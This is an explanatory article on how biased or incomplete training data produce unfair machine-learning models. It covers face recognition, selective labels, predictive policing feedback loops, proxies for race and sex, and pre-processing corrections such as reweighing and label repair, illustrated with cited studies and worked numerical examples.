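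Comparing photographs in pairs avoids this complication. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) presented NIST results for one algorithm on pairs of different men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs of men born in Ghana, a 15-fold difference.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in the training images as a possible cause of such differences. Misses, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, depend more on picture quality. For example, a camera that underexposes dark skin gives the algorithm less accurate features for one group. But NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes, so its results don't show how much of any gap comes from the training data. Mistaken matches had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful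 arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank has repayment records only for the people it lent to, and an employer has performance records only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The people with known outcomes may be very different from the rest, even if their files look the same.

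Suppose 100 people with thin credit files apply for a loan. The loan officer approves 20 who mention in conversation that they have steady jobs, and 18 of them repay. Of the other 80, 40 would have repaid. The bank has outcomes only for the 20 it approved, so its data show a repayment rate of 90% for thin files, when the true rate is 58%. A model trained on those data might approve all 100 applicants, and 42 would default. If the officer had instead approved people less likely to repay than the rest, the data would have made the group look worse than it is.

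To get around this, Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. This works only if applicants have other debts and repay them about as reliably as they would repay a mortgage.

Selective labels can also turn a chance error into a lasting disadvantage. If the company with only 25 recruits from B happens to underestimate the group, it stops hiring from B and never collects the records that would correct the mistake. A company that overestimated B would keep hiring from the group and soon discover its error. Errors in the two directions are balanced at first, but only the ones that hurt B persist. Blattner and Nelson point out a similar problem in credit, where people who can't get loans can't build the history that would make their scores more precise.

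### Policing and feedback loops

Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data it later learns from. PredPol, a commercial program, uses the type, place and time of recorded crimes to forecast where crime will happen. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. Yet Lum and Isaac estimated, using a national health survey and a simulated population of the city, that drug use was fairly even across Oakland.

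Researchers ran a predictive policing algorithm for every day of 2011 and recorded where it would have sent officers. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. This disparity came from unrepresentative records alone, because no crimes found by following the predictions had been added to the data. The researchers then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere.

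This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) noted that it did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on police records. Lum added that the feedback result would hold even if their map of drug use were wrong.

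*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why the loop occurs. The model has one officer, two areas, and an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

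If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles at a random proportion that depends on the starting balls, and the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the 11% rate.

Ensign and colleagues tested this with figures from the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier area, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there.

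Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the data no matter where police patrol. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, only about three percentage points too many. The runaway effect is therefore a danger mainly for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. But in separate simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts still appeared vulnerable to the effect when the data included many reports.

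The researchers also proposed randomly discarding a share of the incidents officers discover in each area, equal to the share of time they spend there. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in the other, the system should discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. With equal crime rates, 100 discoveries would split 90 to 10 before the correction and 9 to 9 after it. In the simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol's forecasts close to the right proportions, although PredPol's remained noisy.

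The correction assumes that officers find crime in proportion to its true rate, and that residents report the same share of crimes regardless of police presence. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reviews research that casts doubt on the second assumption. Across 26 large American cities, a 10% increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. In a national survey of crime victims from 1973 to 2005, people reported 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police, and non-white victims were less likely to report than white victims. Discarding some of the crimes that officers discovered themselves would leave these gaps in the data.

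## Why does removing race or sex not help, and which data defect does the most harm?

Deleting a protected attribute such as race or sex from a model's features may not stop the model from treating groups differently, because the remaining features often still show who belongs to which group. Deletion can also make predictions worse for the people it was supposed to protect. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. American anti-discrimination law encourages it, because basing a decision on race or sex can count as disparate treatment, a separate offence from the disparate impact of a neutral-looking rule.

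### How other features reveal the group

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which a model can infer the protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model learns that people in a certain postcode often default on loans. If postcode correlates with ethnic origin, rejecting applicants from that postcode disproportionately excludes an ethnic group. The bank can't discard every proxy, because facts relevant to a decision can also be reliable signs of group membership.

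Suppose the invented company deletes group membership from its 1,000 hiring records but keeps which side of town each applicant lives on. 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the north, and each group's hiring rate is the same on both sides of town. In the north, the company hired 90 of the 360 applicants from B and 30 of the 60 from A. That is a hiring rate of 29%, compared with 48% in the south. The trained model uses these rates as scores, so a cut-off of 0.4 accepts everyone in the south, which means 90% of A and 10% of B. If managers had been turning away capable people from B, the model would continue the practice even without a record of anyone's group. It would also reject the 60 applicants from A who live in the north.

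A weaker proxy does less damage. If 60% of B and 40% of A lived in the north, the scores would be 0.38 in the north and 0.42 elsewhere, and the same cut-off would accept 60% of A and 40% of B.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which are sets of features that together indicate the group. Lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, which can catch simple proxies but may miss complex ones. For example, if 25 yes-or-no facts are each true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and are otherwise unrelated, any one of them identifies a person's group correctly 60% of the time. Guessing from the majority of the 25 is correct 85% of the time, and with 101 such facts it is correct 98% of the time.

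Developers can measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. An AUC close to 0.5 means those features reveal little about the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, by Marina Ceccon and colleagues, reports this test on seven public datasets. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the Adult census data and 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data.

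Deleting the strongest proxies as well may not be enough. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) removed the protected attribute and the features most correlated with it from the Adult dataset. Models could still predict the attribute from the remaining features, and every income-prediction model performed worse.

### When deletion makes predictions worse

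The effect of removing race or sex depends on what is wrong with the data. In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with known faults, trained models with and without the protected attribute, and checked their predictions against the true outcomes.

| Simulated situation | Effect of deleting the protected attribute |
|---|---|
| College admissions: past disadvantage has lowered one group's skills, and test scores measure those skills correctly | None, because the test scores already contain the difference |
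| College admissions: the groups are equally skilled, but the test understates one group's skills | Accuracy falls, and gaps appear on every fairness measure |
| Lending: women really do repay less often, but the other features don't differ by sex | Approval rates become equal |
| Lending: women are equally creditworthy, but the records understate their repayment | The bias disappears |

When the test understates one group's skills, a model that has the protected attribute can learn that the same score means more skill in that group. Without the attribute, it must treat equal scores as equal skill. Deleting sex worked in the lending examples because the other features were accurate and contained no proxies for it, but real files rarely meet both conditions. A bank would also struggle to tell which lending situation it was in, because a real difference in repayment and faulty repayment records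 can produce very similar data.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give a real example of a feature, family history of colorectal cancer, that is less informative for Black participants. They predicted who would develop the disease within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed the disease at a slightly higher rate (1.5% against 1.3%). Black participants were also more likely to say that they didn't know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants.

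A model without race must give family history the same weight for everyone, so reporting no family history lowers predicted risk equally for Black and white participants. This model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. When the researchers added race and let the weight of family history vary with it, the estimates improved for both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If clinics used the scores to decide whom to screen, removing race would lead them to screen fewer Black patients.

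Unreliable family histories are only part of the explanation. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants still had 38% higher odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several likely causes, including unequal access to screening and care. The model's ability to rank Black participants by risk also barely improved, with the AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

A study of cancer recurrence had more mixed results. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery in southern California. With a cut-off of 5% risk, a model without race and ethnicity missed 3.1% of recurrences among white patients and between 8.3% and 12.0% in the three other groups. A model that included race and ethnicity missed 7.9% among white patients and between 1.6% and 9.2%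 in the other groups.

In exchange, minority patients had more false alarms. The false positive rate for Black patients, for example, rose from 65% to 75%. Khor and colleagues consider a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test, which favours including race. Yet their measure of overall clinical benefit rose only for Hispanic and Asian patients and fell slightly for Black and white patients. Training a separate model for each group lowered the AUC in every group, probably because the smallest had only 490 patients.

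Including race can also do harm if the labels are biased, because the model can use it to reproduce the bias more precisely. Developers therefore need to know whether the features or the labels are at fault before they decide whether to delete race from the data.

### Missing people compared with wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared the harm from different defects by deliberately damaging training data. They either removed members of the disadvantaged group at random or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, and left the test data untouched. None of the models had the protected attribute as a feature, so they could distinguish the groups only through proxies. They measured harm as the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

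The table shows gaps averaged over ten runs. The models were logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. The researchers used the Adult dataset twice, once for sex and once for marital status.

| Positive outcome and groups compared | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap with unaltered data | Disadvantaged group removed | 20% of its positives flipped | All its positives flipped |
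|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income: men, women (Adult) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| High income: married, unmarried (Adult) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| No reoffence: white, Black (COMPAS) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Low violent crime: white, other communities (Crime) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment: white, other (Folktables) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
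| Good credit: over 25, 25 or under (German) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest disease: men, women (NIH) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin tumour: lighter, darker skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two cases, women in Adult and women in the chest X-rays. Even in Adult, removing 80% of the women, which still left well over a thousand, raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09. In all eight comparisons, flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels left the gap at least as wide as removing the group entirely did.

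Removing unmarried people from the Adult training data narrowed the gap. In that dataset, 7% of unmarried people had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained on married people alone probably predicted high incomes more often. It correctly identified 37% of the high earners among unmarried people, up from 29%.

Strong proxies concentrated the harm from wrong labels on the group whose labels were wrong. Flipping all the positive labels for women in Adult cut the model's true positive rate from 53% to 5% for women, but only from 61% to 60% for men. In the COMPAS data, where proxies were weaker, wrong labels hurt both groups, cutting the true positive rate from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap between the two groups narrowed slightly, from 17 to 15 percentage points, but only because the model had become much worse for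 both.

The datasets also differ in other ways. For example, the disadvantaged group is only 11% of Folktables, so flipping its labels changes few records. To isolate the effect of proxies, Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute from Adult and Folktables, one at a time. As the proxies got weaker, flipped labels widened the gap less, especially in Adult, which had stronger proxies to begin with.

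They also tested whether leaving a group out could be better than including it with unreliable labels. With 20% of positive labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. However, the difference exceeded the typical variation between runs only for marital status, where leaving the group out had narrowed the gap even with the original labels. The evidence that leaving a group out can be better is therefore weak.

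### Why leaving a group out did so little harm

A model trained only on group A can predict well for group B if the features relate to the outcome in the same way in both. This may have been roughly true of the datasets Ceccon and colleagues used, most of which are standard tabular ones. More education, for instance, may predict a higher income for women as well as men. The result would not carry over to cases like the earlier example, where career breaks meant different things in the two groups.

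In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated data with three features, weighted differently for a majority and a minority. The weights imply that the majority's best rule would agree with the minority's best rule on only about 40% of minority cases, which is worse than random guessing. When they deleted 99% of the minority, leaving about 60 people for training, the model agreed with the minority's best rule on 69% of cases. When they deleted less, agreement was above 90%.

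Those models were also trained under an equalized odds requirement, so the figures don't isolate the effect of missing records. But they suggest that a model needs enough records from a group to learn a pattern specific to that group.

The same simulations show that poorly recorded features can do serious harm. When Akpinar and colleagues blanked out one of the three features for the entire minority, agreement fell to 63.5%. Ceccon and colleagues did not test this defect, so their results don't show whether it does more or less harm than wrong labels.

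It also matters which members of a group are missing. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports that removing people at random from simulated data had no effect on fairness or performance, apart from degenerate cases. Removing them according to a relevant characteristic, such as salary, created bias. The gaps in Blum and Stangl's model were also selective, since only suitable applicants went missing. The small effects in the table come from random removal, so they are weak evidence of what selective gaps would do.

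Some of the null results are also imprecise. In the German credit data, the gap with unaltered data was 0.07 but typically varied by 0.13 between runs, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers treated the original labels as correct. That is doubtful for COMPAS, where the labels depend on arrests, and for the chest X-rays, where software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If the original labels already undercounted one group's positives, the flipped labels added to an existing bias that was also present in the test data.

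The results are compatible with the large error gaps in face recognition. A program probably needs to train on many faces from a group to tell its members apart, whereas records from other people can be enough to predict income. The measures are also very different. The 15-fold difference between false match rates in Grother's example is only 0.06 percentage points, which would round to zero in the table above.

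Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good records from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using them first to test a model, because a small test sample can reveal a problem that adding the same records to the training set might not fix.

### The Data Bias Profile

Their experiments relied on test data that they had left undamaged, which a developer with a biased file doesn't have. They therefore propose a Data Bias Profile, three measures that a developer can calculate from the file itself if it records the protected attribute.

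The first is the advantaged group's share of the file minus the disadvantaged group's share. In Adult, which is 68% men and 32% women, it is 0.36. The second is proxy strength, measured as before by how well a model predicts the protected attribute. The third, called separation difference, is meant to detect label bias. A developer trains a model on the recorded labels and calculates

separation difference = ½ × [(AUC of A's positives against B's negatives − AUC of B's positives against A's negatives) + (AUC within A − AUC within B)]

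where A is the advantaged group and each AUC is the chance that the model ranks a positive above a negative. If some of B's positives have negative labels, people with similar features end up on both sides of the line, and the model finds it harder to separate B's recorded positives from its negatives. It also tends to score B's members lower. Both effects push the measure up.

When Ceccon and colleagues injected one defect at a time, the measure for that defect generally rose and the other two stayed fairly stable. The main exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed as they flipped more labels. They also used the profile to predict when removing a proxy would help. Marital status in Adult had strong proxies and a high separation difference, and removing the most correlated feature greatly reduced the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. Folktables scored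 low on both measures, and removing a feature made almost no difference.

The separation difference can be high even when every label is correct. The crude hiring model scores everyone in A at 0.5 and everyone in B at 0.25, so every positive in A ranks above every negative in B, and no positive in B ranks above any negative in A. Within each group, the model does no better than chance. The separation difference is therefore ½ × [(1 − 0) + (0.5 − 0.5)] = 0.5, even if all the labels are correct and the groups differ only in their base rates. Thin credit files could also raise the measure, because they make outcomes harder to predict for one group. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data in which the groups differ, and they give no threshold for an acceptable value.

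The measure could also miss a label that accurately records the wrong thing, such as the hospital tool's spending figures, if a model predicts that label equally well in both groups. Parikh and colleagues' method for image labels has a related limitation. It reduces the disparities that biased labels cause only if the developer correctly identifies which group has the cleaner labels.

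## How can training data be corrected before a model is trained?

A developer who suspects a fault in the data can change the labels, the features, the weights of the records or which records are included, and then train an ordinary model on the result. Most of these pre-processing methods work with many types of model. But each assumes something about how the data would look without the fault, and developers can rarely check that assumption from the data alone.

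### Relabelling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out several of the standard methods. They measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of positive labels, which is 25 percentage points in the invented company's hiring record. One of their methods, called massaging, closes the gap by changing labels. It turns some of B's rejections into hires and the same number of A's hires into rejections, so the total number of hires stays at 400. The number of labels to change in each group is

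M = gap × size of A × size of B / total = 0.25 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 60

Afterwards, the file shows 240 hires from A and 160 from B, which is 40% of each group.

To choose the cases, the developer trains a preliminary model on the original file and uses it to score everyone. The developer then relabels the 60 highest-scoring people among B's rejections as hires, and the 60 lowest-scoring people among A's hires as rejections. Kamiran and Calders reason that discrimination is most likely to have decided these borderline cases, and that changing their labels reduces accuracy the least.

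However, the preliminary model learns from the same biased labels. If managers had rejected mothers in particular, it would give mothers low scores, and massaging would promote other people from B. Massaging also changes the same number of labels in each group. If managers had judged A correctly and only turned away capable people from B, it would make 60 correct labels wrong.

### Reweighing and resampling

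Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in the average loss. A record from group s with label y gets the weight

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

P(s) is the group's share of all records, P(y) is the share with that label, and P(s, y) is the share with both. The numerator, P(s) × P(y), is how common the combination would be if hiring had nothing to do with group membership. For people hired from B, the weight is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6.

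| Group and label | Applicants | Share of file | Share if hiring were unrelated to group | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 300 | 30% | 24% | 0.8 | 240 |
| A, rejected | 300 | 30% | 36% | 1.2 | 360 |
| B, hired | 100 | 10% | 16% | 1.6 | 160 |
| B, rejected | 300 | 30% | 24% | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 40% in both groups. Reweighing can also neutralise a proxy. In the earlier example where the company deleted group membership but kept the side of town, the model's scores were 0.29 in the north and 0.48 in the south. With these weights, both become 0.40.

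The formula assumes that the gap in the record should not exist. It gives the same weights whether managers turned away capable people from B or B's applicants were less qualified. In the second case, the weighted data would overstate B's chances. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that some gaps are acceptable. For example, they think an insurer may fairly refuse more men than women if more men have had several car accidents.

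Reweighing can also leave every decision unchanged. Suppose 400 of A's 600 applicants and 100 of B's 400 have experience. The company hired 260 experienced and 40 inexperienced applicants from A, and 55 experienced and 45 inexperienced applicants from B. A model with experience as its only feature would score experienced applicants at 0.63 and the rest at 0.17. After reweighing, the scores would be 0.59 and 0.21. With a cut-off of 0.4, the model would select only experienced applicants in both cases, which means two-thirds of A and a quarter of B. Reweighing equalizes the groups' weighted hiring rates in the training data, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will select them at equal rates.

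A developer who considers experience a legitimate reason for a gap in hiring rates could calculate the weights separately for experienced and inexperienced applicants. That would give equally experienced people the same weighted hiring rate in both groups. The overall gap would narrow from 25 points to 19, and the remaining 19 points would reflect the difference in experience.

For training programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders build a new file by drawing the weighted number of records from each row of the table. Uniform sampling picks the records at random. Preferential sampling duplicates and deletes borderline cases, again using a preliminary model. In the hiring file, it would delete the 60 lowest-scoring hires from A and duplicate A's 60 highest-scoring rejections. For B, it would duplicate the 60 lowest-scoring hires and delete the 60 highest-scoring rejections.

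Kamiran and Calders corrected the training data but left the test data unchanged. On the Adult census dataset, preferential sampling reduced the gap between men's and women's selection rates from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling generally balanced accuracy and equality better than reweighing and uniform sampling.

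The corrections worked best with models that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees. To test this, the researchers used massaged data to train a model that predicts from the labels of the most similar past cases. As they raised the number of similar cases it used from 1 to 19, both its accuracy and the remaining gap tended to increase.

Reweighing takes little programming, because free software libraries such as AIF360 include it, but deciding whether it is appropriate is harder. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such libraries, and 4,212 issue reports and comments about the libraries. Developers often struggled to work out what fairness meant in their setting, which they need to know before they can decide whether a gap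 between groups should exist.

### Estimating and undoing label bias

Weights can undo mislabelling if the developer knows how common the positive outcome really is. In an earlier example based on Blum and Stangl's model, half of B's 600 applicants were suitable, but managers mislabelled 30% of the suitable ones. The file therefore has 210 positive labels and 390 negative ones. Of the 300 people the best rule would accept, 140 have positive labels and 160 have negative ones, so the learner rejects them all.

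Blum and Stangl's correction gives B's positives more weight until positives make up the same share of B as of A, which is half in this example. The weight is 390/210, or about 1.86. The 140 positives now count as 260 against 160 negatives, so the learner accepts this part of the group. Among the other 300 applicants, 70 positives count as 130 against 230 negatives, so the learner still rejects them. These decisions match the best rule. Blum and Stangl find that requiring demographic parity or equalized odds on the biased labels does not adequately remedy the bias in this model.

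But the same 600 rows could also come from an error-free file in which only 210 people were suitable. The weights would then lead the model to accept 300 people, 160 of them unsuitable.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a more general version. They assume that the true labels satisfy whichever fairness measure the developer has chosen, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. The idea is that the labeller tries to be accurate but has a prejudice, perhaps an unconscious one. For demographic parity, this implies a simple relationship for each member of the affected group:

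true odds = recorded odds × e^λ

The odds are the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one, and λ is a single number for the whole group. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm weights each positive record in that group by e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and each negative record by 1/(1 + e^λ). They prove that, with the right λ, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though for a slightly different mix of people.

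Nobody knows λ in advance, so the program finds it by trial. It trains a model, measures how far each group's selection rate is from the overall rate, adjusts λ for each group, recalculates the weights and trains again. If it settled on a rate of 40% for everyone in the hiring file, each hire from B would count twice as much as each rejection from B, the same ratio as in Kamiran and Calders's formula (1.6 to 0.8). Unlike the formula, the program checks the model's predictions, so it would keep adjusting the weights in the experience example, where the formula changed nothing.

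The method assumes that the bias changes the odds of everyone in the group by the same factor. If managers marked down only the mothers in B, a single λ would raise the odds too little for mothers and too much for the rest of B.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets. On Adult, it reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate on recorded labels rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a dataset of American communities labelled as having high or low crime, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Many of these apparent errors are corrections if Jiang and Nachum's assumption about the labels is right, but otherwise the new model is far worse than the old one. These tests can't establish whether the assumption is right.

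They therefore ran another test in which they knew the true labels. In a large set of handwritten digits, they changed the labels of 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the damaged labels identified 88.2% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.2% after reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. This improvement depended partly on the researchers telling the program that 2s should make up 10% of its predictions, their share in the true labels. An employer does not know what share of B's applicants are suitable.

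### Aligning features by rank

If the fault is in a feature, such as a test that understates one group's skills, it makes more sense to correct the feature. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) proposes a method for this. It finds each person's rank on the feature within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

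The paper illustrates this with invented exam scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. People keep their order within each group, and the labels don't change. A developer can also move scores only partway. If the scores moved half the distance, the woman would receive about 688 and the man about 563.

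This repair treats people with the same rank in different groups as equally able. This is appropriate when a test understates one group's skills, but it discards accurate information if past disadvantage has left the groups with different skills. The paper cites a Texas rule that used rank within a group, giving university places to the top tenth of each high school's class. A company that trained a model on repaired features would also have to repair each new applicant's features, so it would need to know the applicant's group.

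The program repairs each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. Suppose half of each group does well in maths and half does well in languages. In group A the same people do well in both, while in group B everyone does well in exactly one. The two groups have identical results in each subject, so the repair changes nothing, but a person's two results together still show which group they belong to.

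A theorem in the paper indicates how well the features must hide group membership to guarantee that a model using them passes the four-fifths rule, which requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Suppose a model selects 25% of B and fails the rule, so it selects more than 31.25% of A. Guessing that everyone selected is from A and everyone else is from B would be wrong for 25% of B and less than 68.75% of A, so the average of the two error rates would be below 46.9%. If no program can predict the group from the features with an average error that low, then no model that uses those features and selects 25% of B can fail the rule. When the selection rate for B is β, the limit is ½ − β/8.

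### Rewriting whole records

Learned fair representations replace all the features at once with a new set of numbers. As Das and colleagues describe it, these numbers should encode the original data well but obscure the protected attribute. Training typically penalizes losing information about the original features, making the label harder to predict, and any difference between the groups in the new numbers. The method can therefore remove group differences that appear only in combinations of features, which a feature-by-feature repair misses.

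However, the new numbers usually have no everyday meaning, so a rejected applicant may not be able to find out what counted against them. Even if one program can't identify a person's group from these numbers, a more powerful one may be able to. And if the recorded labels are biased, the new numbers still have to predict those labels.

Optimised pre-processing, which AIF360 also includes, can change features and labels together. An optimisation program calculates the probability of changing each kind of record into any other kind, then uses those probabilities to draw the new records at random. It keeps the overall data as close as possible to the original while limiting how much the label depends on the group and how far any one person's record may change. For example, a developer could allow small changes to an exam score but forbid adding a degree to the record of someone who doesn't have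 one.

The number of possible records limits this method. Ten features with five values each can be combined in almost ten million ways, so the developer must usually restrict the method to a few broad categories. Strict limits on individual changes can also make it impossible to remove enough of the gap.

Causal methods are meant to remove only the part of a gap between groups that has no legitimate explanation. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) gives the example of a company that prefers men for manual labour regardless of their physical strength. The developer declares strength an admissible feature, meaning that sex may affect hiring through strength but in no other way. The program estimates how the data would be distributed if that were true, then edits the records to match.

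Many earlier methods required the developer to supply a diagram showing which features cause which. Others needed no diagram but could distort the relationships between features. In the manual labour example, such a method might edit the data until every man was strong and every woman was weak. CausalPre avoids this by grouping closely related features into small, overlapping sets and preserving the relationships within each set. Zheng and colleagues report that it achieved strong fairness by their definition while maintaining the models' predictive performance.

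The developer must still decide which features are admissible, and the program can't check that decision. If the company measured strength with a test that understated women's ability to do the job, declaring the test result admissible would keep women at a disadvantage.

### Searching for better weights

A program can also find weights by trying many sets and keeping the ones that work best, instead of calculating them from a formula. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), Saini, Hernandez and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, a search method inspired by natural selection. It started with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. It trained models with each set, favoured the sets that gave the best combinations of performance and fairness, and mixed and randomly altered those to produce new ones.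 The search ran for 50 generations, or 1,000 sets in total.

The researchers compared these evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's formula and with equal weights on 11 datasets, including two on depression after childbirth. For each method, they found the Pareto frontier, the set of models where improving either performance or fairness would worsen the other. They scored each frontier by the area it covered on a graph of the two measures. The benefit of evolved weights depended heavily on the fairness measure.

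| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets (of 11) where evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 |
| Accuracy | Similar rates of missed positives | 2 |
| AUC | Demographic parity | 7 |
| AUC | Similar rates of missed positives | 5 |

Saini and colleagues warn that demographic parity can improve because predictions get uniformly worse for every group, so larger gains on that measure don't necessarily mean that anyone received better decisions. Overall, the formula's frontiers were not significantly better than those from equal weights. The formula may still have changed the models, because the scoring system rewards methods that offer many compromises between performance and fairness, and the formula's single set of weights provides roughly one.

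A search can also give each record its own weight. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions, the technique described earlier for finding wrong labels, to estimate how each training record affects the model's errors in each group. It then reduces the weight of records that help the advantaged group and harm the other, while limiting how much overall performance may fall.

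Yang and colleagues tested two versions on seven datasets with four fairness measures, making 28 combinations. The version that gives all the harmful records the same reduced weight cut unfairness by more than half in 17 combinations, and the version that chooses a separate weight for each record did so in 19. The average improvement was about 50% for both. But the program counts errors against the recorded labels, so if many capable people in B have negative labels, a record that helps the model recognise them will appear to increase errors in B.

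### Balanced hiring data that still disadvantaged older applicants

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, tested a simple correction on data in which they could estimate the label bias. The data came from an audit study, an experiment in which researchers send out fictitious applications that are alike except for one characteristic, in this case age. For this one, researchers had sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities and recorded which CVs led to a callback. The younger applicants were about 30 and the older ones about 50 or 65.

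Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones. The researchers had made the CVs comparable, so the rates should have been equal. In ordinary hiring data, some of that gap might reflect differences in skill.

Sariola and colleagues equalised the callback rates in the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who had not received a callback. On the full dataset, this would remove about a quarter of the older applicants. They then trained models to predict callbacks and had each select the top 16% of applicants. To measure fairness, they subtracted the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's. A positive result means the model was more likely to select unsuitable applicants if they were young.

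They also repaired the labels. A model estimated each applicant's chance of a callback at their actual age and again as a member of the other age group. The program used the difference to identify the labels that age had probably affected. It then moved callbacks from some younger applicants to the same number of older ones until both groups had the same callback rate.

The results below are for a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

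| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap in false positive rates (younger minus older) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equalised by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

In an ordinary test on the original labels, deletion would appear to have slightly overcorrected, leaving a model that favoured older applicants. But the same model favoured younger applicants when tested on the repaired labels. For a neural network, the gap on repaired labels was 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%.

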